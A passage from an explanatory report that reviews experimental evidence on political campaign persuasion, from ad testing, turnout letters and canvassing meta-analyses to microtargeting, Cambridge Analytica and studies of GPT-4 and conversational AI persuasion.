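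Dan Siroker, who ran the test, later estimated that the improvement brought in an extra $60 million in donations. That estimate depends on the better page keeping its advantage for the rest of the campaign and the extra subscribers giving as much as everyone else, so the sign-up rates are much better evidence than the donation estimate.

The 2012 campaign did the same with fundraising emails. Staff tested as many as 18 versions on small groups of subscribers, then sent the winner to the full list, which Nickerson and Rogers put at 20 million addresses. The campaign told Bloomberg Businessweek that one winning email, with the subject line "I will be outspent", raised more than $2.6 million.

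In these tests the campaign optimised sign-ups and donations rather than votes. Both are useful, and more money lets a campaign buy more of everything else, but most people who join a candidate's mailing list probably support him already. Pacific Standard's *Obama’s Not-So-Big Data* concluded that data work did not win the 2012 election and that Obama's own analysts would readily admit it.

This is the part of campaigning most like the way AlphaZero learned, because the results are fast and plentiful, and a program can score them without a human judge. A campaign could let an AI system run the whole loop, and the system would probably become very good at getting people to click and donate.

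### What the campaigns' own ad tests show

Campaigns spend much of their money on television and online video ads, but field experiments on these ads are expensive and rare, so campaigns test them in surveys instead. They usually keep the results private, but *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) uses the 2018 and 2020 archive of one testing company, Swayable. The archive held 146 experiments on 617 ads from 51 Democratic or left-leaning campaigns, with about half a million respondents. It included every candidate-persuasion video the company had tested, so nobody could leave out the ads that failed.

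Each respondent watched either a campaign ad or an unrelated public service video, for instance about texting while driving, and then rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate on a scale from 0 to 10. Hewitt and colleagues wanted to know whether some ads were really better than others. Even identical ads would get different results in tests of this size, so they estimated how much variation chance alone would produce and subtracted it:

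variance of true effects ≈ variance of measured effects − variance due to chance

The square root of what remains is the spread (standard deviation) of the true effects. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects the spread for 2018 from 1.5 to 1.4 points.

| Races | Average number of people per ad | Average effect on vote choice | Spread of true effects |
|---|---|---|---|
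| 2018 | 479 | 2.3 pp | 1.4 pp |
| 2020, below the presidency | 348 | 1.2 pp | 0.5 pp |
| 2020, presidential | 717 | 0.8 pp | 0.3 pp |

The spread in the ads' effects was about half the average effect, so ads 50% more persuasive than average were fairly common. But the absolute differences are tiny, and for the 2020 races below the presidency, the data are consistent with all the ads being equally persuasive.

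Hewitt and colleagues then asked whether anyone could have picked the better ads in advance. Research assistants coded the ads for features that academics and consultants consider important, including tone, messenger, emotional appeal, use of facts and production quality. The researchers had 39 chances to find a feature that worked in the same direction in every type of race where they tested it, and they found one. "Pushier" ads did more to improve opinions of the candidate in both sets of 2020 races, but not to change vote choice. The assistants often disagreed about which ads were pushy. Together, the main features explained up to 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice in the 2020 races below the presidency, according to the errata, but none of it in the presidential race.

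A strategist therefore can't learn what makes a good ad in one election and apply it in the next. This makes consultants' experience less useful, and probably also an AI system's training on old campaigns. It makes testing during the campaign more valuable.

Hewitt and colleagues estimated the value of testing ads by simulating a Senate campaign that makes several ads at $15,000 each, tests them at $2.50 per respondent, and spends the rest of its money showing the one that tests best. Based on earlier research, they assumed that ordinary television advertising costs $200 per net vote. The simulated tests were noisy, as real ones are, so the campaign sometimes chose the wrong ad.

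The best strategy was to spend between 10% and 13% of the media budget on testing. A campaign with $1 million would gain about 1,600 votes on top of the 5,000 it would gain without testing. A campaign with $5 million would gain about 15,200 on top of 25,000. The richer campaign gains about six times as many votes in total with five times the money because it can afford more tests and then show the winning ad to more people.

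In a state where five million people vote, 15,200 net votes is a lead of 0.3 points. In a tied race with σ at 4, that lead raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 53%. The smaller campaign's chance of winning rises by only about 0.3 percentage points. A gain of three percentage points is worth paying for, but a campaign gets all of it only if its rival doesn't test too.

Testing has spread on the Democratic side. Swayable worked in 6 of the 30 closest House races in 2018 and 20 of the 36 closest in 2022. Its *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* claims that the company ran tests for the overwhelming majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts in 2025. It also reports that the top tenth of ads can persuade on any topic. But even if every ad were equally persuasive, the top tenth would still look impressive, because chance would have raised those ads'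 test results.

Four of the Hewitt paper's eight authors declared a financial interest in Swayable. This doesn't make the archive less complete, but the estimate of what testing is worth assumes that an ad that does twice as well in a survey also does twice as well on television, and nobody has checked that.

### When the proxy misleads

According to the paper's *Online Appendix*, watching an ad in a survey has very roughly 100 times the effect on stated vote choice that seeing it once on television has on actual votes. If every ad's effect shrank by the same factor, the best ad in the survey would still be the best on television. If some effects shrink more than others, the campaign could pay to air the wrong ad. Survey participants have agreed to watch, whereas viewers at home may leave the room. Some ads may also make a strong first impression that soon fades, and a survey taken immediately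 afterwards would favour them.

Hewitt and colleagues give some reasons for optimism. When other researchers retested policy ads after six months, those that had done better the first time tended to do better again. Reviews of other kinds of persuasion have also found that survey results usually predict behaviour reasonably well. But repeating a survey mainly shows that its results are stable, and stable results could still be a poor guide to behaviour.

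Obama's persuasion calls are a clearer example of a misleading proxy. In surveys six to ten weeks after the calls, about 80% of the effect remained. Nickerson reports no sign of it at 12 weeks. The election was more than eight months away. A campaign that judged the calls by the first survey would have considered them a success, with a 5-point effect, despite having no evidence that they gained any votes in November.

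The most famous failure of a campaign model is a weaker example. In 2016, Hillary Clinton's campaign used a computer model called Ada to help decide where she should travel and advertise. She didn't visit Wisconsin during the general election and lost the state by less than a point. Public polls there had also shown her ahead. If the campaign's own surveys had the same bias, its support scores would have been biased too, and collecting more data in the same way wouldn't have helped.

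That would be a proxy failure, since what people told pollsters differed from how Wisconsin voted. But it concerns the size of Clinton's lead, not which messages worked, and it doesn't show that she lost the election because of the model. She campaigned heavily in Pennsylvania and lost it by a margin similar to Wisconsin's. Even if she had won Wisconsin, she would still have lost the presidency.

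Campaigns may soon be tempted to test ads on an even cheaper proxy, language models told to react like voters. In the simulation by Hewitt and colleagues, making six ads instead of one and testing them on 20,000 people costs $125,000, of which $50,000 goes to finding respondents. AI tools can reduce the cost of making the ads, and replacing the respondents with language models could reduce the rest. The models would also give a campaign something like the simulator that AlphaZero had.

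Those models would need to respond to persuasion the way people do. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having people talk with an AI persuader and report their beliefs after each of its messages. About half of the people barely moved, while the others shifted early and then drifted partway back. Language models given ordinary instructions to play the listener didn't reproduce these patterns. They scored about 65 on a 100-point scale of human likeness, compared with 80 for real people and 81 for a purpose-built simulator that tracked a set of connected beliefs.

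Another language model judged that comparison, and most of the topics were general, such as whether social media makes people stupid, so a score of 81 doesn't show that anyone can simulate a swing voter. The choice of simulator also changed which AI persuaders ranked highest. A campaign that used the wrong simulator could run millions of tests and still choose the message that works best on language models rather than on voters.

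## What ordinary campaign contact and advertising achieve

Turnout experiments give the strongest evidence of what human campaigners can do, and the clearest standard for judging an AI system that does the same work, because they don't rely on simulated voters or survey answers.

### Getting people to vote

In *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (2008), Gerber, Green and Larimer tested whether people are more likely to vote if others will find out whether they did. Before Michigan's August 2006 primary, they randomly chose 80,003 households to receive one of four letters and sent nothing to another 99,999. Every letter told people to do their civic duty and vote. The results come from *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials.

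| What the letter contained | Increase in turnout |
|---|---|
| The appeal to civic duty only | 1.8 pp |
| The appeal and a notice that researchers were studying the recipient's voting | 2.5 pp |
| The appeal and the household's own voting record | 4.9 pp |
| The appeal and the neighbours' voting records | 8.1 pp |

Turnout in households that got no letter was 29.7%. About 20,000 households received each version, so the margin of error on each increase is at most about 0.7 percentage points.

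The letter with the neighbours' records cost $1.93 for each extra vote, compared with about $20 for a typical door-to-door campaign and more than $35 for phone calls. It also raised turnout in three later elections, though not in the presidential election of November 2008.

A candidate couldn't count on such a large effect. The Michigan primary was quiet, with only one contested statewide race and a turnout of 17.7% of registered voters. Many of the households that were shown their neighbours' turnout records also phoned to be taken off the mailing list. That reaction would be a bigger problem for a candidate, who needs those people's votes, than it was for the researchers.

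Text messages have a much smaller effect. During the 2018 midterms, researchers and Vote.org, a nonprofit that registers and mobilises voters, enrolled about 7.1 million people in more than two dozen states and randomly chose who would receive texts. Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* reported in 2026 that the texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points. The margin of error would be about 0.1 points even if only one person in ten received no text, so the effect is probably real. Messages about early voting only led people who would have voted anyway to vote sooner. Texts raised turnout only if they mentioned Election Day and applied some social pressure, for instance by pointing out that voting records are public.

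Votes gained by texting can be expensive, even though each text is cheap to send. VoteAmerica's *2018 cold sms overview* puts the cost at $44.56 per extra vote in one test in Texas and Florida, where the texts raised turnout by 0.50 percentage points. That is more than the older figures for canvassing and phone calls. The texts cost about 22 cents per person, and most of that must have been for sending them, since everyone received one of a few standard messages. A language model that wrote the texts for free would therefore hardly reduce the cost.

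Mann (2020), in *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?*, studied Resistbot, an early chatbot that people used to send messages to Congress. Before a 2019 election in Wisconsin, the bot reminded users to vote and told them where and when to do it. Turnout rose by 1.8 percentage points, and tests in 2018 had found smaller but statistically significant increases. The bot predates today's language models. Its users had also chosen to contact a political service, so they were probably easier to mobilise than people who get a text from a stranger. The same reminder sent as an ordinary text might have worked just as well, so the experiment doesn't show whether conversation helps.

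All these experiments measure turnout, regardless of which side the voters support. If 80% of the people on a campaign's list are supporters, 100 extra voters from that list add 60 votes to its lead. Even if everyone on the list were a supporter and each text raised the recipient's chance of voting by 0.25 percentage points, the campaign would have to text 20 million people to gain one point in a state with five million voters, which is four times as many people as vote there.

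### An average of zero

Persuading people to change sides seems to be even harder, at least near a general election. For *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) collected every public study they could find that credibly isolated the effect of mail, calls, visits or ads on Americans' choice of candidate. Most of the 40 studies they found were randomised experiments. They combined the estimates in a meta-analysis, an average that gives more weight to more precise results, and grouped the studies by type of election and timing.

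| Election and timing | Average effect on support | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 pp | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 pp | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 pp | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 pp | 1.44 to 5.03 |
| Primaries | 4.51 pp | −1.40 to 10.42 |

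The best guess is that campaign contact in the last two months of a general election persuades about one voter in 800. Kalla and Broockman think the evidence allows for at most one in 175. Unreliable survey answers can't explain the result, because the average effect in experiments that compared official precinct totals was −0.02 points. Kalla and Broockman also learned of at least five experiments with null results that nobody had written up, so estimates from the published studies are more likely to be too high than too low.

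However, the interval in the first row is narrow largely because of one mail experiment, which estimated an effect of 0.01 points. It is so much more precise than the other studies that it carries roughly 70% of the weight. A rough recalculation without it gives an average of about 0.4 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 1.2. That is still consistent with no effect, but also with an effect that could decide a close state.

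Kalla and Broockman describe the effects in primaries as clear and significant, but that interval includes zero. The evidence of effects on ballot measures is much stronger.

Their conclusion revives the "minimal effects" view that political scientists formed in the 1940s and 1950s. Critics of the original studies argued that campaigns only look weak because opposing efforts cancel out. That objection doesn't apply to experiments that randomise individuals, because the rival campaign doesn't know who received the extra letter and can't respond to those people alone.

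### Nine more studies, on the doorstep

Few of the 40 studies covered face-to-face conversation, which usually raises turnout more than mail or calls do. The eight that measured personal contact late in a campaign found an average effect of −2 points, with a standard error of 1.7, and that estimate is too imprecise to be much use. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran nine studies with Working America, a canvassing organisation that campaigns on economic issues.

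Their design avoids the problem of missed calls that made Obama's 2012 phone test so expensive. Working America first recruited voters to an online survey on dozens of topics, so that voters would be less likely to connect it with a later visit. Canvassers then went to their homes and waited until the right person came to the door before starting either the real conversation or a placebo one. The researchers could then compare the two groups using only people who had answered the door, so voters who were out didn't dilute the result.

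In the real conversation, the canvasser asked which issue mattered most to the voter and which candidate they currently preferred, then talked about the candidates' records on that issue. In the experiments measured within two months of the 2016 election, in Ohio, North Carolina, Florida and Missouri, the average effect on support was −0.25 percentage points, with an interval from about −2.2 to 1.7. When Kalla and Broockman combined their late-campaign results with the earlier ones, the average effect of personal contact was 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66. An AI system whose conversations still had an effect of 2 points on polling day, or one voter in fifty, would exceed the top of that range.

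The canvassers were competent. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary, visits by the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points, measured a week later. In North Carolina in 2016, its visits raised turnout by nearly two points, 43% more than earlier research would predict.

The visits may not have been very memorable, though. In a survey in Kalla and Broockman's appendix, only 38% of the people Working America had canvassed recalled any in-person contact from a campaign, compared with 24% of those it hadn't canvassed.

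These results allow a rough comparison between mobilising and persuading. If each conversation with a supporter who might stay at home raises the chance of voting by two points, 10,000 conversations would add about 200 votes. At the average effect of 0.58 points, 10,000 persuasive conversations would switch 58 people, adding 116 votes to the lead because each switch also takes a vote from the opponent. Kalla and Broockman likewise conclude that the canvassers would have produced fewer net votes by persuading. But at the top of the interval, persuasion would add 332 votes, so mobilising isn't certain to be the better choice.

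### How early gains disappear

Campaigns can often persuade people months before a general election. Kalla and Broockman found four studies, two of them their own, that measured an early effect and then checked whether it lasted. Three of the four also tested similar contact late in the campaign. The table gives the change in support in percentage points, with 95% margins of error.

| Contact and race | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured near the election or after it | Late contact |
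|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislature | 3.0 ± 2.0 | −0.7 ± 4.1 | 1.6 ± 4.3 |
| Television, governor of Texas | 5.4 ± 3.3 | −0.2 ± 2.7 | 1.2 ± 3.5 |
| Canvassing, US Senate seat in Ohio | 5.9 ± 4.7 | −0.2 ± 5.9 | −0.8 ± 4.1 |
| Canvassing, state legislature in Washington | 5.8 ± 4.7 | 1.9 ± 6.7 | not tested |

The four studies agree well and together make a good case that early persuasion fades. Each is less convincing on its own, because every figure in the second column is compatible with a surviving effect of more than two points.

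Chance may also explain some of the apparent fading. All four studies had found an early effect, which chance had probably inflated, so a second measurement would tend to be smaller even if nobody had changed their mind. Early contact doesn't always work either. Canvassing for the same Ohio Senate race in late May and early June changed support by only about half a point. Seven kinds of advertising and mail in another early experiment had no clear effect. Kalla and Broockman get a clearly positive average for early contact, 3.16 points, only when they leave that experiment out.

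The Texas television ads for Governor Rick Perry lost their effect within a week. The effect of Obama's persuasion calls lasted several weeks longer. A campaign can repeat a message until polling day to counter this fading, but the last column of the table gives little reason to expect the repeats to work.

### Why voters are hard to move

Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that most Americans can choose between two candidates by the party labels on the ballot, even if they know nothing else about them. Few voters now hold a mixture of views that might draw them to the other side, so telling them about the candidates' positions mostly gives them more reasons to support their own party.

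Timing matters in this account because the two main ways campaigns persuade people both work less well near the election. One is to give people information they didn't have. By the last weeks, the news has usually covered the main arguments, and voters have taken in as much as they want to. The other is to make an issue seem more important for a while, for example by running ads about health care so that people think about it when they choose. Late in a campaign, both sides are doing this at once, and voters have all the main issues in mind anyway.

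This would explain why persuasion works better on ballot measures, which have no party label. A test in North Carolina fits this explanation. After talking about the presidential and Senate races, canvassers left leaflets about two other races. The leaflets raised support by about 9 points in a nonpartisan race for the state supreme court and by about 3.5 points in the race for governor, where the ballot listed the candidates' parties. But the uncertainty intervals overlap, so the difference could be chance. Some people may also have answered the survey at home with the leaflet in front of them.

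Besides party labels, these elections also differ in how much voters already know. Voters have often heard very little about a ballot measure or a judicial candidate, so a leaflet may provide most of their information. That could account for much of the pattern. Rival messages also don't explain why the effect of the Texas ads faded within a week, when the general election was still many months away. People may have forgotten the ads.

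Another possibility is saturation, where one more ad may do nothing for voters who have already seen a hundred, even though the first hundred mattered. Kalla and Broockman answer that most voters in their studies were not visited by any other campaigner, and that contact works in hard-fought primaries. This is a good reply for canvassing but a weaker one for television, since 92% of the people in the appendix survey recalled seeing campaign ads on television.

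The new studies' estimate for voters without a party is 4.3 points, but the interval runs from −5.4 to 14.0, so the data don't show whether these voters are as persuadable as they might seem.

Kalla and Broockman allow for late persuasion in one rare situation, when a candidate holds unusually unpopular positions and the other side spends heavily on finding the voters who would object to them. In Oregon's 2008 Senate race, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and sent letters only to those who shared its view. Many of them hadn't realised that the Republican senator did not consistently share it. The letters raised support for his opponent by 3.9 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 6.6. Most voters don't answer surveys, so a campaign couldn't use this method across a whole state.

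In Ohio in 2016, Working America used its own earlier experiment to choose whom to visit in the final weeks, and support for Hillary Clinton rose by about 2.8 points among the voters it reached. This was not a randomised test. Working America used the same approach in the Ohio Senate race and two North Carolina races, and the average rise across all four races was 0.9 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 3.0. Kalla and Broockman accept that these successes could be due to chance.

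### Small effects that may still be real

Ads usually do better than this in survey tests such as Swayable's. Kalla and Broockman attribute much of the gap to timing, because researchers usually run survey experiments far from an election and ask for people's views right after showing the ad. Participants also hear no reply from the rival campaign. Many survey experiments ask about issues, and people may change their minds more easily about issues than about which candidate to support.

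A 2020 paper by Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck casts some doubt on the importance of timing. They tested 49 ads on 34,000 people in 59 experiments, run weekly during the 2016 presidential campaign. On average, an ad changed a candidate's rating by about 0.05 on a five-point scale. The effect on vote choice was less than one percentage point and too small to distinguish from zero. Ads had similarly small effects early and late in the campaign, in battleground states and elsewhere, and on Democrats, Republicans and independents.

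For a presidential race, the two methods give fairly similar estimates. The surveys suggest an immediate effect of somewhat under a point, and the field experiments suggest a late effect between zero and about half a point. Most of an immediate effect probably disappears before polling day, so both results could easily be right.

Television advertising may matter more in races for lower offices. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw studied elections from 2000 to 2018, in part by comparing neighbouring counties across television market boundaries, where similar voters saw different amounts of advertising. They reported in 2022 that candidates who had more ads than their opponents gained votes at every level, that the gains were much larger below the presidency, and that they came mainly from persuasion. This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, because campaigns choose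 where to advertise. But it covers a gap in Kalla and Broockman's evidence, which includes only two estimates for television in the last two months of a general election. Those were −0.4 and 1.2 points, with margins of error of about two and four points.

Online advertising has had larger randomised tests. In a study published in 2023, Minali Aggarwal and colleagues evaluated an $8.9 million programme of ads against Donald Trump in 2020. It ran for eight months among two million voters in five battleground states, with a randomly chosen group left out. The ads had no clear effect on turnout overall. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points (standard error 0.2) among people whom a model classed as leaning towards Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 points (standard error 0.3) among those leaning towards Trump. The difference between the two groups was barely statistically significant. The experiment couldn't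 show whether the ads changed anyone's choice of candidate, because its outcome data came from the voter file, which records whether people voted but not for whom.

Hunt Allcott and colleagues instead removed political ads for six weeks before the 2020 election from the feeds of randomly chosen people in a sample of about 37,000 Facebook users and 26,000 Instagram users. Their 2025 paper reports no detectable effect on turnout, political knowledge, polarisation or opinions of the candidates. Most of the presidential ads were aimed at the party's own supporters, and many asked for money, so they may not have been very persuasive to begin with. The experiment also removed both sides' ads, so it did not test what happens when one campaign stops advertising and its rival continues.

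Most of the other experiments measured the effect of one letter, visit or ad, but a campaign may reach the same voter dozens of times. Ten contacts worth 0.1 points each would add up to a full point if their effects didn't fade or overlap. Detecting the effect of one such contact would take about 3.9 million people in each group, by the sample-size formula for campaign tests. Kalla and Broockman suggest randomising whole strategies instead, for example by having a party draw lots to decide which legislative districts it will target. The party would have to leave some winnable districts alone for comparison.

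## Microtargeting voters with personal data

A message can have an average effect near zero because it wins over some voters and puts off others. A campaign that could tell these voters apart might do much better than the field experiments suggest. Microtargeting is an attempt to do this by using personal data to choose which message each voter or small group receives.

People also use "microtargeting" to mean something simpler: choosing whom to contact at all. The abortion-rights group in Oregon's 2008 Senate race did this when it wrote only to voters who shared its view, and campaigns do it whenever they sort a voter file by turnout or support scores. We can call this selection, and reserve "tailoring" for choosing what to tell each person. Selection is useful whenever some people respond more than others, while tailoring is useful only if different people respond best to different messages,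 which is a much stronger requirement.

### When tailoring pays

Suppose half the voters in a district rent their homes and half own them. A campaign has one ad about rents and another about property tax. The table shows how many percentage points of support each ad gains.

| | Renters | Homeowners | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent ad | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Property tax ad | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Showing everyone the rent ad gains 2.5 points. Showing each group its own best ad gains 3.5, the average of 4 and 3, so tailoring is worth one extra point. In general,

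gain from tailoring = Σ_g w_g × max_m e(g, m) − max_m Σ_g w_g × e(g, m)

Here w_g is the share of voters in group g, and e(g, m) is the effect of message m on that group. In the term before the minus sign, each group gets the message that works best on it, while in the term after it, everyone gets the single message that works best on average.

Tailoring messages to different voters gains nothing if the same message is best for everybody. Suppose the rent ad gained 4 points among renters and 2 among homeowners, and the tax ad gained 3 and 1. Renters would be the better people to contact, but the rent ad would work better for both groups, so knowing who owns a home wouldn't help the campaign choose between the ads.

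Bad data can also cancel the benefit of tailoring ads. With the numbers in the table, a campaign that puts people in the right group 80% of the time gains 3.0 points instead of 3.5. At 60% accuracy it gains 2.5, the same as if it showed everyone the rent ad, and below that tailoring does worse.

The campaign also has to find out the numbers in the table. It would need about 9,800 homeowners per ad to detect the tax ad's two-point advantage over the rent ad, according to the sample-size formula for campaign tests. It would need a similar test for every other group it wanted to treat separately.

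The example also shows how a study can exaggerate the benefit of tailoring. Without tailoring, a campaign would realistically show everyone the best single ad, and tailoring gains only one point more than that. A study that instead compares well-matched ads, which gain 3.5 points on average, with badly matched ones, which gain 1, would find a difference of 2.5 points.

Microtargeting may achieve even less with real ads. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021) notes in *Does Microtargeting Work?* that research consistently finds the effects of political ads to be small and uniform. If an ad works about equally well on everyone, tailoring ads to different voters gains little.

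### What campaigns know about voters

The political scientist Eitan Hersh examined campaign databases and found that they rely mostly on public records, such as voter registration and census data, rather than the detailed files on each voter's views that popular accounts of microtargeting often assume. In *Voters Perceived in Social Networks and Consumer Files*, a chapter of his book *Hacking the Electorate*, Hersh (2015) explains that campaigns concentrate more on mobilising partisans and racial minorities in places where these records clearly indicate voters' party or race. But the records are a poor guide to who is persuadable.

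In a review of Hersh's book *Hacking the Electorate*, Pack quotes its conclusion that "even the most sophisticated campaigns often misperceive voter preferences". Pack adds that British parties also depend on a small amount of data they gather themselves and a much larger amount of publicly available data.

Mistakes of this kind can lose votes, and a general message avoids that risk. In a survey, Hersh and Brian Schaffner showed different groups of voters messages from an invented congressional candidate called Williams. Voters rarely preferred messages aimed at their own group to general ones, and they disliked messages meant for somebody else, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Barack and Mitt, take note*.

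Campaigns can buy more data now than when Hersh did his research. In an interview with the Oxford Internet Institute, the researcher Kobi Hackenburg says consultancies and technology companies may supply estimates of personality, views on specific issues and browsing history. He doubts such intimate data would make messages much more persuasive.

### What Cambridge Analytica could do

Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, claimed it could infer people's personalities from their online behaviour and sway them with messages aimed at their psychological weaknesses. Reports that the company had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users led to investigations in several countries, and it closed in 2018.

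In 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission ruled that Cambridge Analytica had deceived Facebook users with a personality quiz app that falsely promised not to collect their names. A British parliamentary committee concluded the same year that relentless targeting of people's fears and prejudices was contributing to a "democratic crisis". Neither body measured whether the ads had changed any votes.

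Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, came closer to testing the company's claims. It examined the company's computers and told Parliament in October 2020 that the company had mostly used well-known methods and commonly available software. Its models had some success with the people whose data was used to build them but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some employees had doubted the models' predictions.

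Researchers were also sceptical. According to Tufts Now, Hersh told a Senate committee in 2018 that there was little evidence the company had swayed the electorate. He called it implausible that it could have targeted voters effectively using personalities predicted from Facebook likes. Aleksandr Kogan, who built the data-gathering app, saw "almost no chance" that the data had helped any campaign in 2016, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Technologist at Heart of Cambridge Analytica Privacy Scandal Defends Himself* (2018). Kogan had an obvious interest in playing down the scandal, as Nix did in talking up his product.

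The idea had some basis in research. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, cite research in which a computer with 300 of a person's Facebook likes judged that person's personality more accurately than a spouse did. But for microtargeting to succeed, personality also has to predict which political message will work on someone, and the tailored message has to work better than the best general one. Simchon and his co-authors think the company most likely exaggerated its claims and that its actual impact is hard to establish.

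### Testing tailored messages

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) compared tailoring with the right alternative in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*. Their main experiment had two stages:

1. In 2022, they showed more than 23,000 people video ads about either an immigration bill or a universal basic income, and used the results to train a model that predicted which ad would work best on whom.
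2. They randomly assigned more than 5,000 people to see no ad, a random ad, the ad that had done best overall, or the ad that the model picked for them using one to four personal characteristics.

The model's picks changed people's views about 70% more than the best single ad did, according to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. The gain in the example of renters and homeowners was 40%. However, picking an ad by one characteristic, such as party, worked as well as using several, so the campaign would not need much personal data. The advantage over the best single ad appeared mainly on one of the two policies, and it was smaller in another experiment, where the model chose which policy to talk to people about.

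A 70% improvement would still be a small gain in a presidential race. Ads in the 2020 race gained an average of 0.8 points in Swayable's tests, and 70% more would add about 0.6 points. The actual gain may be smaller, since party labels probably make a presidential vote harder to change than an opinion of an unfamiliar bill.

David Rand, one of the co-authors, told MIT News that a company selling widgets on Facebook can see who bought one and keep improving its targeting, but that campaigns rarely get such reliable feedback.

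Simchon and his co-authors tested something closer to what Cambridge Analytica had advertised. They took ten real political ads from Facebook and used a language model to score how much each would appeal to people high in openness to experience, a personality trait linked to seeking out new things. About 1,240 people in Britain then took a personality test and rated the ads' persuasiveness from 1 to 5. The rating fell by 0.07 points for every standard deviation of mismatch between the person and the ad in one study, and by 0.08 in a repeat.

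The researchers then had AI models rewrite ads in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it. The effect shrank to 0.01 with GPT-3, which could be due to chance, and to 0.03 with the more capable ChatGPT. Because these tests compared two versions of the same ad, they measure the effect of rewording better than tests in which the ads also differed in subject.

Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects can matter at scale. Their simulation counts people as persuaded when their rating of an ad rises past the midpoint of the rating scale. By that measure, perfect matching persuades 2,490 more people out of every 100,000 than typical matching does. A shift of that size in votes would decide many elections, but ratings like these have a correlation of about 0.41 with people's attitudes or intentions, so they account for only about a sixth of the variation.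 The simulation also doesn't compare matched ads with the best single ad.

In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford reanalysed data from a study of personalised ads and found that effectiveness varied far more between ads than it did with personalisation. A campaign would do better to find a good ad before trying to match it to personalities.

If personality matching does help, warning people about it may not protect them much. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tried pop-up warnings in three studies, and matched ads were still more persuasive.

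### Messages written for one reader

Tappin's model could only choose among existing ads, but a language model can write a new message for every voter. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested this on 8,587 Americans. Participants reported ten facts about themselves, including their age, occupation, religion and party. GPT-4 then wrote many of them a 200-word argument on one of four issues.

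Some participants read a message tailored to between one and nine of their own characteristics. Others read one tailored to characteristics they didn't have, or one that GPT-4 had written without any personal data. A control group read nothing. The table gives the increase in support over the control group, in percentage points.

| Issue | Tailored correctly | Not tailored | Tailored to the wrong person |
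|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

On average, the untailored messages did slightly better than the correctly tailored ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published figures gives an interval from about 3.6 points in favour of the untailored messages to 0.9 points in favour of tailoring. The experiment is consistent with a small benefit from tailoring but not a large one.

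The NATO results show why the choice of comparison matters. Correctly tailored messages beat incorrectly tailored ones by almost five points, so GPT-4 was clearly using the personal data in a way that affected readers. But the untargeted message moved readers even further. A study that compared only the two tailored groups would have missed this and reported a success for microtargeting.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments for a policy may be the ones that appeal to almost everyone. GPT-4 may also have misjudged what different groups believe, or reduced each group to its most common opinion and so written for a stereotype. The instructions for the tailored messages also required GPT-4 not to reveal that it knew anything about the reader, which may have made those messages a little less natural.

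If GPT-4's limitations were the problem, a better model could produce a different result. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agree with two critics that their study doesn't prove personalisation ineffective, and repeat that their result may be a lower bound. GPT-4 wrote the messages in July 2023, so as a measure of what AI systems can do, the experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

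### Tailored conversation

Hackenburg and Tappin, whose earlier studies had pointed in different directions, then worked together on a much larger one. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults talked with AI systems that tried to change their minds about political issues. The researchers tested three ways of using personal data:

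- **Prompting:** The model received the person's initial position on a scale from 0 to 100, along with the person's own written explanation of it.
- **Fine-tuning:** The researchers trained the model on earlier conversations that came with the participants' positions, explanations and nine facts about them, such as age and party.
- **Choosing replies:** At each turn, the system drafted at least 12 replies. A second model, which also had all the personal data, picked the one that it predicted would be most persuasive.

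On average, personalisation made the conversations 0.43 points more persuasive (interval 0.22 to 0.64). The gain was similar for every method and never exceeded one point. In the same experiments, telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive.

This is the best available estimate, and it suggests that tailoring helps, but only a little. Suppose a campaign held these conversations with a million people in a state where five million vote, and each one-point shift in attitude became a one-point shift in support on polling day. Personalisation would then persuade about 4,300 more people and add 8,600 votes to the lead, or 0.17 points. With σ at 4, that would raise the chance of winning a tied race from 50% to a little under 52%. The real gain would probably be smaller, as with other effects measured in surveys.

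Personal data may add so little because people reveal their concerns in conversation. Someone who objects to a policy because of its cost will usually say so, and any competent persuader, human or AI, can then talk about cost. The unpersonalised systems could do this too, so the experiment measured only the extra value of knowing something about the person beforehand.

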